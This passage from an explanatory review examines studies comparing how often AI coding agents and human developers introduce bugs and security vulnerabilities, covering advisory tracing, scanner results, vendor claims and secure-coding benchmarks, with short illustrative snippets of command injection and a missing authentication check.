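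The word "negligible" is also misleading, because a small Cramér's V can go with a large ratio when the outcome is uncommon. V runs from 0 to 1, and researchers conventionally call anything below 0.1 negligible. If 10% of the pull requests in the fourth period introduced a bug, a V of 0.068 would mean about 8% for agents and 12% for people. The agents' rate would be one-third lower, which few maintainers would consider negligible.

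The agents' bug rate also fell sharply between the second and third periods. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest that developers had learned to work with the agents or that the agents had improved. But data collection ended on 20 November 2025, so people had less time to find bugs in the later pull requests, which would lower the measured rate even without any improvement. This doesn't affect the comparison between agents and human developers in the same period.

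Selection remains a problem because the sample contains only merged work. Maintainers merged 77% of the agents' pull requests (38% of Devin's), compared with about 85% of human ones, so reviewers may have caught many of the agents' bugs by rejecting the pull request. The researchers also didn't match pull requests by type of task, so some of the gap could come from agents doing more of the easy work. About three quarters of the merged agent pull requests they drew on came from Codex, so the result is weak evidence about the other four agents.

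This is still the best of the three comparisons. It suggests that merged agent code in popular Python projects was no buggier than merged human code in 2025, and perhaps somewhat less buggy.

### From bugs to vulnerabilities

A lower bug rate means a lower vulnerability rate only if agents' bugs are no more likely than people's to be exploitable:

vulnerability ratio = bug ratio × (share of agent bugs that are vulnerabilities / share of human bugs that are vulnerabilities)

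If 1% of human bugs and 2% of agent bugs were vulnerabilities, an agent-to-human bug ratio of 0.57 would mean a vulnerability ratio of 1.14. None of the three studies measured these shares.

Results for bugs and vulnerabilities may differ. In Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, Hanqing Zhao, who founded Vibe Security Radar, describes agents building features without authentication, the check on who is using them. Such a feature works normally for honest users, so the tests pass and nobody reports a bug. The flaw won't appear in a study that counts bug fixes until someone looks for it as an attacker would. Human developers also forget authentication, and Zhao doesn't compare how often each does.

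### How Vibe Security Radar finds its cases

Vibe Security Radar avoids this gap by starting from published advisories. Its method page divides the process outlined earlier into six stages. The first loads advisories from two public databases, OSV and GitHub's, and the second searches the US government's vulnerability database for links to fix commits. If there is still no fix commit, the third searches GitHub for commits that mention the advisory's number. The fourth runs git blame, and the fifth checks for AI signatures, ignoring ordinary bots such as those that update dependencies. In the sixth, a language model evaluates the AI-signed commits.

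The model first reads the fix and describes the vulnerability's type, its cause and the files that matter for security. Blame then runs only on those files, so part of the sixth stage happens before the fourth. Next, the model uses its description to judge each AI-signed commit and explain how the commit led to the flaw. If the model considers all of the commits unrelated or unlikely causes, the software drops the case.

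This should remove a lot of false blame, but only from the AI cases. The model never checks the unsigned commits, so the project has no confirmed human cases to compare with its AI cases.

The pipeline behind Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* also seems to have changed over time. The method page lists Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small and cheap model, as the judge, while the public dashboard attributes the newest verdicts to GPT-5.4. The code page describes a quick screening with about 80% precision, followed by an investigation in which a model can use Git up to 50 times. According to the same page, the software also splits squashed pull requests back into their original commits, which should recover some signatures that squashing would have hidden.

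In the more thorough version, the model classifies each vulnerability by whether AI-written code *helped* cause it. This test is looser than whether an agent introduced the vulnerability, so a case could count even if a person wrote half of the faulty logic.

### The monthly counts

The project found about 18 AI-linked vulnerabilities in the last seven months it covered in 2025. It then found six in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. The March figure covers only about the first 20 days, since The Register dates the resulting total of 74 to 20 March. The dashboard of Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* shows 78 by 24 March, 43 of them critical or high in severity.

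This rise doesn't necessarily mean that agents are getting worse, because the counts are based on when an advisory came out, not when an agent wrote the code. The number of vulnerabilities people discover in a month depends on all the agent code written up to then. If agents wrote the same amount of equally risky code every month, and people found a small, constant share of the remaining flaws each month, the tenth month would bring almost ten times as many discoveries as the first. Agents' output was also growing quickly. In Khosravani and Mockus's data, agents' share of commits in projects that use them roughly quadrupled between December 2025 and March 2026.

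Better detection may have added to the rise, unless the team reran each new version of its software on the old advisories. AI tools for finding vulnerabilities were also improving at the same time.

OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that people run on their own computers and connect to chat apps, accounts for about 20 of the 74 cases and five of the ten most recent ones on the dashboard. In one of these, OpenClaw was supposed to accept messages only from approved senders, but it also compared the list of approved IDs with senders' display names, so an attacker could get in by changing their display name to an approved ID. With so many cases from one project, a single security researcher who takes an interest in it can change the monthly count.

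### Why most cases involve Claude Code

Claude Code accounted for 27 of the 35 cases in March, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Code Tools Linked to Increased Vulnerabilities in Software*. Zhao told Infosecurity Magazine that this is mostly because Claude Code always leaves a signature, while Copilot's inline suggestions leave none. More precisely, Claude Code leaves a signature by default. It is also very widely used, and Zhao said it accounted for over 4% of all public commits on GitHub in the month before the interview.

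Claude Code's 77% share of the March cases is higher than its share of agents' work. It made half of the signed agent commits in Khosravani and Mockus's newest data, which excludes Copilot. This difference doesn't show that Claude Code is riskier than other agents. An advisory usually requires a project that somebody cares enough about to examine, so an agent used mainly for small personal projects could write many commits and rarely appear on the list.

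### The estimated undercount

Zhao estimates that the real number of AI-linked vulnerabilities is five to ten times what the project detects, or roughly 400 to 700. He bases this on projects like OpenClaw, which has more than 300 advisories and relies heavily on AI-written code. Its developers have removed most of the AI signatures, so the team can confirm only about 20 cases.

OpenClaw alone could account for much of the estimate. If AI wrote the code behind all 300 of its advisories, the count misses 280 of them. For the total to reach 400, the other 54 confirmed cases would then have to represent only 100 actual cases, an undercount by a factor of less than two. For the total to reach 700, they would have to represent 400, a factor of about seven. The low end of the range is therefore quite plausible, while the high end requires other projects to have lost most of their signatures too.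 Neither figure includes vulnerabilities that never got an advisory.

The team plans to recognise AI-written code by its style, such as its variable names and error handling. This is hard to do reliably when humans wrote most of the code, as Horikawa and colleagues showed with their detectors.

### A tempting division

These figures do not establish the rate at which agents introduce vulnerabilities. By 24 March, the software had scanned 46,831 advisories and found a fix for 24% of them, or about 11,200. The 78 AI-linked cases are 0.7% of those, while agents wrote between 1.6% and 6.7% of the commits in projects that use them. Taken at face value, these percentages would make agents two to ten times as safe as people.

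The two percentages describe different software, though. Khosravani and Mockus calculated the commit share only for projects with at least one signed AI commit, while the advisories come from all kinds of projects, including many that have never used an agent. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) shows how much the choice of projects matters. In a large set of important open-source packages, 2.93% of commits over the year to July 2026 disclosed AI use, and the monthly share rose from 0.48% to 5.32%. In 15 well-known repositories that the analyst firm RedMonk had picked, a narrower search found only 0.54%, and two of the repositories supplied most of the matches. Dividing 0.7% by 0.54% gives 1.3, which makes agents look riskier than people.

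The advisories also include many old vulnerabilities that agents can't have introduced. Assuming the four-year median delay used earlier, only about 7% of the vulnerabilities found between May 2025 and March 2026 would have entered the code during those months. That is about 830 of the 11,200, and the 78 traced to agent commits are 9.4% of that 830.

| Advisories in the total | AI-linked share | Agents' share of commits | Apparent ratio |
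|---|---|---|---|
| All 11,200 with a fix | 0.7% | 6.7% | 0.1 |
| All 11,200 with a fix | 0.7% | 1.6% | 0.4 |
| All 11,200 with a fix | 0.7% | 0.54% | 1.3 |
| About 830 from recent code | 9.4% | 6.7% | 1.4 |
| About 830 from recent code | 9.4% | 1.6% | 5.9 |

The same 78 cases can make agents look ten times as safe as people or almost six times as dangerous. The estimate of 830 recent vulnerabilities is also very uncertain. If the median delay were 1.2 years, as in Li and Paxson's lower bound, about 2,500 of the vulnerabilities would be recent, and 3% of those would be linked to AI.

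Missing signatures also distort the comparison between agents' share of all commits and their share of the commits that introduced vulnerabilities. If signatures were missing equally often from both groups, both shares would be too low by the same factor, and the comparison would change little. OpenClaw suggests that the rates differ, because it has a great many advisories but hardly any signatures, and so adds far less to the AI-linked share of vulnerabilities than it should. Multiplying the 78 cases by Zhao's factor of five to ten doesn't correct this unless the commit share also includes unsigned work.

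To get a usable rate, the researchers would have to count the signed agent commits and the human commits in one set of projects since a fixed date, then run the same language-model check on every blamed commit, whether an agent or a human made it. Much of the software for this exists, since the pipeline already finds the blamed human commits but doesn't examine them.

### The missing comparison

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published vulnerability rates for both agents and people based on tracing vulnerabilities to the commits that introduced them. The work on advisories by Segal and colleagues doesn't provide these rates because it covers only the commits that fixed vulnerabilities.

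Nobody seems to have published a study that joins the Linux kernel's `Fixes` and `Assisted-by` tags. Under the kernel's documentation, an AI assistant that finds a bug should also write the fix and put both tags on it, so a commit with both tags is one where AI helped to repair something. To find bugs that AI helped to introduce, a researcher has to follow the `Fixes` tag back to the older commit and check whether that commit has an `Assisted-by` tag.

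A comparison of kernel commits would have few vulnerabilities to count at first. About 1,850 of the commits for Linux 7.3 had the `Assisted-by` tag. At the rate Nguyen and colleagues found for the kernel, 0.46% of commits, eight or nine of those would introduce a vulnerability, and people would probably find fewer than one within six months. Ordinary bugs are far more common and people find them much sooner, so the first kernel comparison will almost certainly be about bugs as well.

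## Evidence from scanning agent and human code

Unlike the tracing studies, scanner studies directly compare the security of agents' and people's code, but their results conflict. The largest scan of pull requests found security smells in a smaller share of agents' work than of people's. Other scans found more warnings in AI code than in human code, and one flagged 6.5 times as many functions in AI code.

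### What a scanner can and cannot see

Scanners flag code that matches known risky patterns, such as this line, adapted from code that an agent wrote in *SWE-chat*:

```python
subprocess.run(f"make {target}", shell=True)
```

The line inserts the text in `target` into a command and passes the command to the operating system. An attacker who can choose that text can add a second command that deletes the user's files. The scanner Semgrep flags this as possible command injection. The line might still be harmless, for example in a private script that only the developer runs.

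Scanners are much worse at noticing code that is missing. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, describe a web application in which an agent added a check for an access key to the new routes but left 11 older ones open. In simplified form:

```js
app.use('/api/v1', checkKey, newRoutes)   // needs a key
app.post('/transcribe', handler)          // open to anyone
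```

Both lines are ordinary, so a scanner could not find the flaw without information that the second route was meant to be private. Logic errors are hard to detect for the same reason. For example, the login page in another application looked up the user's email address but never checked the password.

These blind spots can bias a comparison. Access control and authentication failures made up 43% of the vulnerabilities Deng and colleagues found in AI-written applications. Suppose the share is also 43% for agents but 20% for people (an invented figure), and a scanner misses all of these failures and finds half of the other vulnerabilities. If agents and people each introduced 100 vulnerabilities, the scanner would flag about 28 from agents and 40 from people. Agents would look about 30% safer despite being equally risky.

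In return, scanning avoids the delay before people discover vulnerabilities, and both sides get the same search.

### Fewer smells in agents' pull requests

Kraishan started from 33,596 agent pull requests in AIDev and 4,027 human ones, and scanned the 8,933 with changes in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. The scan covered only the lines added in those pull requests, about 1.35 million in total.

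| Author | Pull requests scanned | With a security smell | Median lines changed, all pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 571 | 1.6% | 96 |
| Codex | 4,570 | 2.5% | 63 |
| Devin and Copilot | 2,326 | About 3.3% (derived) | 61 and 76 |
| Claude Code | 241 | 9.5% | 495 |
| All agents | 7,708 | 2.9% | |
| Human | 1,225 | 4.6% | 52 |

The odds ratio for all agents compared with people is 0.63 (95% interval 0.47 to 0.85). Codex strongly influences this result because it accounts for 59% of the scanned agent pull requests. If all five agents counted equally, their average would be about 4.0%, much closer to the human figure.

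Claude Code's 9.5% represents only about 23 pull requests, so the true share could be anywhere from 6% to 14%. Kraishan also compared smells per line and found negligible differences between people and each of the five agents, but the measure used, Cliff's delta, was almost certain to be negligible with this data. It is the chance that a random agent pull request has more smells per line than a random human one, minus the chance that it has fewer. More than 90% of pull requests in every group have no smells, so most comparisons are ties and delta is close to the difference between the shares in the table. For Claude Code, that difference is 4.9 percentage points and the reported delta is 0.05.

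Claude Code's median pull request is almost ten times as long as the human median, but its pull requests are only twice as likely to contain a smell, which suggests that its individual lines are no riskier than human-written ones.

Most of the gap between agents and people comes from possible passwords and keys written into the code, which appeared in 0.9% of agent pull requests and 2.2% of human ones (about 27 pull requests). Kraishan's scanner used a list of text patterns for eight types of weakness, and such patterns can't reliably distinguish a real password from a placeholder in a test. An early version of one pattern also flagged ordinary import statements as path traversal, a flaw that lets an attacker read files outside the intended folder. This inflated the count about 150-fold until Kraishan corrected it.

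The agent and human pull requests also come from different mixes of projects. All the human pull requests come from 810 repositories where agents also worked, but only 9,750 of the 33,596 agent pull requests come from those repositories. Part of the 0.63 could therefore reflect which projects use agents. The code dates from December 2024 to July 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

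### More warnings in newer agent code

SWE-chat covers January to September 2026 and has unusually good author labels, because the developers it studied had installed a tool that logs their sessions with agents and records who wrote each committed line. The researchers ran Semgrep on each project before and after every commit and counted the new warnings.

| Who wrote the commit | New warnings per 1,000 added lines |
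|---|---|
| Agent (at least 99% of lines) | 0.47 |
| Agent and person together | 0.15 |
| Person only | 0.12 |

By this measure, agents introduced 3.8 times as many warnings per line as people. But the line counts behind the rates look odd, because the agent-written commits come from 41% of the sessions yet can have contributed no more than about 6% of all added lines. A larger share would have pushed the overall rate past 0.13, which is barely above the human rate.

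The human-only commits must therefore contain very many lines. Some of these lines may come from generated files or bundled third-party code. If such files made up three quarters of the human lines and triggered no warnings, the rate for the code people wrote would be 0.48, the same as for agents. Repeating the analysis without those files would show how much of the gap remains.

A third of the new warnings came from one rule about GitHub Actions, a service that automatically runs jobs such as tests. The rule flags jobs that load a third-party component by version tag, because the component's owner could later point the tag at malicious code. The risk is real, but it concerns one line in a configuration file, so these warnings are weak evidence of how securely an agent writes the program itself.

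### Comparing single functions

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compares AI and human versions of the same functions. It uses 787,562 human-written functions from about 34,000 GitHub repositories. Three language models each wrote their own version of every function from its description and its first line, which gives its name and inputs. Semgrep then scanned both the human and AI versions.

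| Language | Human functions with a warning | AI functions with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 5.7% to 8.0% |
| Java | 3.0% | 6.1% to 19.6% |
| C | 8.9% | 6.7% to 9.4% |

The gap is widest in Java, mostly because of one model, DeepSeek-Coder. About 62% of its Java warnings were for writing sensitive information to log files or leaving debugging code in place. In C, human code had more high-severity warnings than any model's code, largely for possible buffer overflows.

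The C result also depends on whether warnings are counted per function or per line. In C, functions written by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B triggered 17% fewer warnings per function than human ones, but roughly 50% more per line. The AI functions were about half as long as the human ones overall, and Improta and colleagues think this is partly because they leave out error handling and unusual cases. A function that does less has fewer places for a flaw, and nobody tested whether the AI functions worked, so neither figure is clearly the right one.

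The models also wrote each function in one attempt, without seeing the rest of the project or running tests, so they were not acting as coding agents. The human functions came from published projects, where other people may already have reviewed and repaired them. The study therefore compares a model's first draft with a person's finished code, and its models are far behind current ones.

Improta and colleagues also tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 of the functions. Semgrep flagged 30.2% of Claude's versions and 22.7% of the human ones. The difference was clearest in Python (28.0% against 15.5%) and not significant in Java. Claude's functions were nearly as long as the human-written functions in Python and Java, so missing code explains less of the result.

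However, the 600 functions came from a set chosen because at least two of the older models had done badly on them in similar ways. A function could be included even if its human version had no flaws. If newer models share some of those weaknesses, this selection makes Claude look worse than it would on ordinary functions.

### Figures from companies that sell security and review tools

CodeRabbit sells an AI tool that reviews pull requests. CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) compares 320 open-source pull requests that AI helped to write with 150 written by people. It gives 10.83 issues per pull request for AI and 6.45 for people, a ratio of 1.7. Most of the categories it lists, such as formatting, naming and readability, have nothing to do with security. Security issues were "up to 2.74×" as common, presumably the ratio for the type of security issue with the highest ratio and not for all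 security issues together.

The ratio of 1.7 is per pull request and is not adjusted for size. CodeRabbit treated every pull request without signs of AI as human, so unlabelled AI work in the human group probably brings the ratio closer to 1.

CodeRabbit sorted the issues with its own classification, and its own AI reviewer probably found them. Unchecked reports from AI reviewers can include many false alarms. Deng and colleagues checked 2,125 distinct problems that AI auditors had reported and confirmed only 1,186 (56%). If CodeRabbit's reviewer raises more false alarms on AI code than on human code, the ratio is too high. The company also has an interest in the result, since its post ends by recommending its product as a remedy.

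A widely repeated claim that AI coding leads to ten times as many vulnerabilities comes from *4x Velocity, 10x Vulnerabilities* (Nussbaum, 2025), by a product manager at Apiiro, which sells application-security software. According to IT Brew (2025), the company examined thousands of repositories belonging to developers at Fortune 50 companies. By June 2025, AI-written code was producing 10,000 new security findings a month.

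The tenfold figure in TechRadar's *AI is creating code faster* compares the number of findings in June 2025 with the number in December 2024. The article also presents it as a comparison between developers who use AI and those who don't, but a change over time doesn't show a difference between those groups. The increase also doesn't show that AI code got worse, because the companies' developers may have produced more of it. If they produced ten times as much AI code in June as in December, findings per line would be unchanged, and if they produced eight times as much, findings per line would have risen by 25%.

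In the title of Apiiro's report, the "4x" compares developers with and without AI assistance, while the "10x" compares June with December. Dividing ten by four therefore doesn't show that AI code has 2.5 times as many vulnerabilities per commit. The findings are also not confirmed vulnerabilities, although the title calls them that. Apiiro's figures do suggest that security teams at these companies had far more findings to deal with, which matters to those teams whatever the rate per line.

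### Studies without a human group

Several studies examine only AI-written code. They can show which flaws occur and how often a particular method finds them, but not whether people would have written more secure code.

Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026), in *Trust but Verify?*, used a language model to look for security smells in 4,022 agent pull requests from AIDev and checked part of the work by hand. They found at least one smell in 38.9% of the pull requests. Supply-chain problems, which concern the outside components and services a project relies on, made up 82.3% of the smells.

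Their most useful result for a comparison is that people, rather than agents, introduced 67.6% of the genuine leaked passwords and keys in these agent-assisted pull requests. Kraishan's scan attributed everything in an agent's pull request to the agent, so its figure for hard-coded credentials may include some that people added.

Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, ran Semgrep on code before and after 675 security-related agent pull requests, also from AIDev. New warnings appeared in 104 of them (15.4%). Of the 853 warnings in total, 109 came from a single pull request, which maintainers rejected. More than a third of the warnings were for inefficient regular expressions, which are text-matching patterns that run so slowly on certain inputs that an attacker can use them to slow or stall a program. Human developers' security-related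 pull requests might trigger just as many warnings, since such work often involves sensitive code.

Deng and colleagues have the strongest evidence that the flaws are real. They randomly picked 200 of 984 vibe-coded web applications that were live on the internet. Users create vibe-coded applications mostly by describing what they want to an AI agent. To qualify, a project had to have an AI-written first commit, and AI had to have written at least 90% of its commits and at least 90% of its lines.

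Claude Code and GitHub Copilot each audited every application twice, with different security instructions. Another agent then checked whether an attacker could exploit the reported flaws and tried harmless tests on the live sites. Two of the researchers examined each remaining case and kept only those that both judged exploitable, which left 1,186 vulnerabilities. Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one vulnerability, and about two thirds of the vulnerabilities were of high or critical severity. Broken access control was the most common type, affecting 64% of the applications.

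The audit shows that live vibe-coded applications are often insecure, but the researchers didn't audit human-written ones the same way. Deng and colleagues cite a figure of 3.74% for broken access control from OWASP, a non-profit that tracks web security, but warn against a direct comparison because OWASP's data come from different applications and methods. Much of the difference between 64% and 3.74% could come from how hard the auditors searched, so the 17-fold ratio may overstate how much riskier vibe-coded applications are.

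A fair human comparison group would also have to match the users' experience and the scale of their projects. Half of all the vibe-coded projects the researchers collected went from first to last commit in about eight days or less, and many users of such tools have little programming experience. Small sites that beginners built by hand in a week might have many vulnerabilities too. If these users couldn't have built an application without AI, the relevant comparison may even be with no application at all.

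### Why the results disagree

| Study | Tool | Measure | Ratio of AI to human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Text patterns | Pull requests with a smell | 0.63 |
| SWE-chat | Semgrep | New warnings per line | 3.8 |
| Improta and colleagues, Python | Semgrep | Functions with a warning | 1.0 to 1.4 |
| The same, Java | Semgrep | The same | 2.0 to 6.5 |
| The same, C | Semgrep | The same | 0.8 to 1.1 |
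| The same, Claude Opus 4.8 | Semgrep | The same, on 600 difficult functions | 1.3 |
| CodeRabbit | Probably its own AI reviewer | Issues of all kinds per pull request | 1.7 |

Whether agents or people look worse in the C result depends on the unit, but the choice of unit can't explain why Kraishan and SWE-chat disagree. In Kraishan's data, every agent had a larger median pull request than people did, so counting per line would probably make agents look even safer and widen the gap between the two studies.

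Differences between the scanning tools explain more of the disagreement. Kraishan, Rabbi and colleagues, and Sakib and colleagues all studied agent pull requests from AIDev, yet they report problems in 2.9%, 15.4% and 38.9% of them, respectively. They selected different pull requests, but they also looked for different problems. Kraishan's eight patterns cover neither the GitHub Actions rule behind a third of SWE-chat's warnings nor the supply-chain problems that dominate in *Trust but Verify?*. If agents write fewer passwords into code but set up more automated jobs carelessly, both Kraishan and SWE-chat could be right.

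The code also came from different places and had received different amounts of review. The pull requests Kraishan scanned went to projects with more than 100 stars, whose maintainers could ask for changes or reject the work. The scan included rejected pull requests as well as accepted ones, but people probably take more care when contributing to a popular project. SWE-chat records commits by early adopters of a new logging tool, some of whom may have worked alone on projects that nobody else reviewed. Nobody reviewed the AI-written functions in the benchmark.

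The agents and the ways people use them also changed between the studies. Deng and colleagues tested the effect of both changes by returning to 70 points where an agent had introduced a vulnerability and giving newer models the same work, three times in each setup.

| Setup | Runs that repeated the vulnerability |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra with a short request | 25.7% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6-Luna) | 39.5% |
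| Stronger model (GPT-5.6-Sol) | 26.2% |
| Terra, told that the code should be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Terra, with extra security instructions | 11.9% |
| Terra, with a detailed technical request | 45.7% |

Rewording the request to the same model changed the risk by a factor of four, more than switching models did. Deng and colleagues think the detailed requests made the agent follow instructions more literally and rely less on its own judgement about security. Two groups of developers who word their requests differently could therefore get quite different results from the same agent, and a scan of the finished code wouldn't show why.

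The before-and-after studies of projects that adopted Cursor or agents don't resolve the disagreement, because they use scanner warnings to measure code quality in general. A more direct test would run Semgrep and Kraishan's patterns on the same agent and human pull requests, excluding generated files, and report each type of warning separately. That would show how much of the disagreement comes from the tools. A blinded check of a random sample of the warnings would show whether those in agent code are as likely to be real vulnerabilities as those in human code.

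## Evidence from giving agents and humans the same task

Giving agents and humans the same tasks keeps differences in the work they choose from affecting the comparison. However, researchers still have to choose the tasks, and most recent tests either take the human code from old commits or include no human code.

### Early studies of code assistants

The first comparisons tested code-completion tools, not agents. In 2022, Owura Asare, Meiyappan Nagappan and N. Asokan took 153 known vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects and gave GitHub Copilot the code as it stood just before a person wrote the vulnerable lines. Copilot repeated the flaw in about 33% of cases and wrote the fixed version in about 25%. In the rest it wrote different code, which may or may not have been secure.

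Two user studies compared people who had an assistant with people who didn't. Neil Perry and colleagues gave 47 people security-related tasks, such as encrypting text and writing a database query. The 33 who could use an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex model wrote less secure code than the 14 who worked alone, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Gustavo Sandoval and colleagues asked 58 students to program a shopping list in C. They concluded that assisted students produced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than unassisted students.

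The tasks may explain part of the disagreement. Perry's participants had to know, for example, which encryption method was safe, while Sandoval's mostly had to handle memory correctly. The samples were also small. If half of 14 people write secure code, the 95% interval for the true share runs from 27% to 73%. Both studies measure the effect of giving a person an AI tool, so they provide little evidence about an agent that writes the whole change itself.

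### Developers, a language model and three agents on SWE-bench

SWE-bench is a collection of real GitHub issues from Python projects, each paired with the developers' own fix. For *Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?*, Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) gave Meta's Llama 3.3 each of 21,294 issues, along with the files the developers had changed, and had it write a patch. They also used published patches by three agent systems for the 2,294 issues in the benchmark's test set.

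They ran three scanners on the changed files before and after each patch, and counted a new vulnerability only if at least two scanners flagged the same file. The counted vulnerabilities are unconfirmed scanner warnings.

| Patches by | Issues | Semgrep | CodeQL | Bandit | At least two scanners agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 21,294 | 323 | 62 | 1,055 | 185 |
| Developers | 21,294 | 9 | 41 | 1,348 | 20 |
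| OpenHands | 2,294 | 447 | 64 | 1,383 | 195 |
| AutoCodeRover | 2,294 | 5 | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| HoneyComb | 2,294 | 19 | 3 | 37 | 2 |

Llama introduced about nine times as many agreed warnings as the developers, but before the agreement rule was applied, the totals were nearly equal, at 1,440 for Llama and 1,398 for the developers. Bandit raised 1,348 of the developers' warnings, and the rule counts a Bandit alert only if Semgrep or CodeQL supports it. The developers' agreed count therefore could not have exceeded 50, however many of those Bandit alerts were real. Llama probably did write less secure code, since Semgrep and CodeQL both flagged it more often, but the factor of nine depends heavily on the rule.

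Like Improta and colleagues' study, this one also compares people's finished code with a model's first drafts. The best of the three agents resolved only 29% of its issues, so maintainers would presumably have rejected many of the agents' patches, along with any flaws in them.

Sajadi and colleagues do not report how many of the developers' 20 warnings fall within the 2,294 issues given to the agents. If the warnings were spread evenly over all the issues, about two would, which is roughly the number AutoCodeRover and HoneyComb produced. OpenHands produced 195, of which 47 were in test files or scripts for reproducing the bug. The other 148 came from 15 issues, and three of those issues accounted for 124. One OpenHands patch was more than 500,000 lines long. Excluding the test files and scripts, OpenHands had about 70 times as many warnings as expected from the developers, but only about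 seven times as many affected issues.

None of Llama's flaws appeared in the same files or issues as the developers' flaws, and Sajadi and colleagues conclude that language models introduce distinct vulnerabilities. The lack of overlap is weak evidence, however, because flaws were so rare that only about 0.2 issues would be expected to overlap by chance. The types of flaw are better evidence, since Llama's patches had 54 cases of eval injection, in which a program runs text from a user as code, and the developers' patches had none.

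These results are weak evidence about agents in late 2026 because the systems tested are now old. OpenHands and AutoCodeRover ran on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, and Llama 3.3 is from the same period.

### Rebuilding the moment a person introduced a flaw

Newer benchmarks repeat Asare's idea with agents and whole projects. *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025), first released as *SecureAgentBench*, started with 4,993 vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. It used B-SZZ to find commits that may have introduced them, which gave candidates for 1,632 vulnerabilities. It then ran an input known to trigger each flaw. For 254 vulnerabilities, the input triggered the flaw after the candidate commit, but not before that commit or after the fix.

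After further checks, 105 tasks remained. For each one, the agent gets the project as it was before the introducing commit and a description of the feature or change the developer was making. The description doesn't mention security. The researchers then run the project's tests, try the triggering input again and scan the new code with Semgrep.

SusVibes, which Zhao and colleagues released in December 2025, also uses real vulnerabilities from Python projects. Chen and colleagues point out that it takes the code from just before the vulnerability was fixed. The developer who introduced the vulnerability may have worked on a much earlier version, so the agent isn't in quite the same position.

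The newest scores come from *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (LSCBench; Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which turns each of 150 vulnerabilities into three tasks. The agent fills in the affected functions, rewrites the affected files, or rebuilds a larger part of the project. The agent works without internet access and never sees the tests.

| Benchmark | Best agent | Working code | Working and secure code |
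|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes, first version | SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 61% | 10.5% |
| SecureVibeBench | SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.7% | 23.8% |
| LSCBench | Claude Code with Claude Fable 5 | About 90% | 25.1% |

The last two rows have similar scores but used different tasks, so they don't show whether agents improved over the year. SecureVibeBench covers only memory errors in C and C++. In LSCBench, the six agents together wrote working and secure code in 34% of attempts at memory-safety tasks, but in less than 1% of attempts at tasks where the code had to withhold sensitive data. Wu and colleagues also selected vulnerabilities from large projects whose fixes touched many files and lines, which makes their tasks harder than ordinary work.

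Adding one sentence that asked for secure code raised GPT-5.6-Sol's score from 24.7% to 46.2%. If researchers gave these tasks to people, the participants might suspect that a study by security researchers is about security, so the agents would need the same hint for a fair comparison.

### Tasks chosen because a person failed

All three benchmarks start from code in which somebody left a vulnerability, so the original developers have a failure rate of 100% by construction. The benchmarks therefore can't show whether an agent that fails 60% of the tasks is safer than people, even though its failure rate is lower.

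Suppose people do 10,000 tasks and introduce a vulnerability in 100 of them. A researcher builds a benchmark from those 100, and an agent introduces a vulnerability in 60. The agent's overall risk also depends on how it does on the 9,900 tasks the researcher left out.

| Agent's failure rate on the other 9,900 tasks | Agent's vulnerabilities in all 10,000 tasks | Agent-to-human ratio |
|---|---|---|
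| 0% | 60 | 0.6 |
| 0.4% | 100 | 1.0 |
| 1% | 159 | 1.6 |

If h is the human failure rate over all tasks, f the agent's failure rate on the benchmark and q its failure rate on the other tasks, then

ratio = f + q × (1 − h) / h

When humans rarely introduce vulnerabilities, even a very low agent vulnerability rate on the tasks humans completed securely can affect the ratio of agent to human vulnerability rates more than everything the benchmark measures. If humans introduce vulnerabilities in 1% of tasks, each additional percentage point in the agent's rate on those securely completed tasks raises the ratio by 0.99.

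Chance also distorts the comparison. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 tasks are tricky enough that people introduce a vulnerability half of the time, and that the rest are harmless. People then fail 100 tasks, which become the benchmark. Equally careful people trying those 100 tasks again would fail only about 50 of them. The agent's 60% should be compared with that 50%, so the agent would be slightly riskier than people even though the benchmark seems to show the opposite.

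Agents wrote secure code only a quarter of the time, but the people who first wrote this code scored zero, so it would also be a mistake to read the agents' low scores as evidence that people do better.

To estimate an overall ratio, researchers would have to add a random sample of tasks in which the original developer introduced no known vulnerability and weight the results by how common each kind of task is. They could instead get a fair human failure rate for only this kind of task by giving the existing tasks to other developers.

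SecureVibeBench partly avoids the selection, because Chen and colleagues also looked for flaws other than the original one. In 4.9% of attempts, the agent's code worked and lacked the original flaw but triggered a new Semgrep warning. When they excluded warnings that the developer's own patch also triggered, the share fell to 2.6%. They infer that people introduce fewer security issues than agents. But this comparison doesn't give a human rate, because it never counts warnings that appear only in the developer's patch. When Chen and colleagues checked 120 flagged programs by hand, about half were false alarms.

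The models may have seen the projects in training, which can also distort the scores. Security experts on Wu's team read 20 failed attempts by each agent and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the original project's code, including its vulnerability. These failures repeat a human developer's mistakes and may not predict how the agent would handle a new task. A model might also remember the fixed version, which would make it look safer than it is.

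### Agents copy flaws from nearby code

An agent's risk of introducing a vulnerability also depends on the project's existing code. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks in two versions of the same project (*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*). Similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one version and insecure in the other.

The test used 20 pairs of task versions built from five real C and C++ projects, and each agent attempted each version five times. An attempt counted as secure if the project compiled and a known attack input no longer triggered the flaw. In one task, the missing code needed a bounds check, and another file had similar logic. GPT-5.6 Sol included the check when that file had one and left it out when it didn't.

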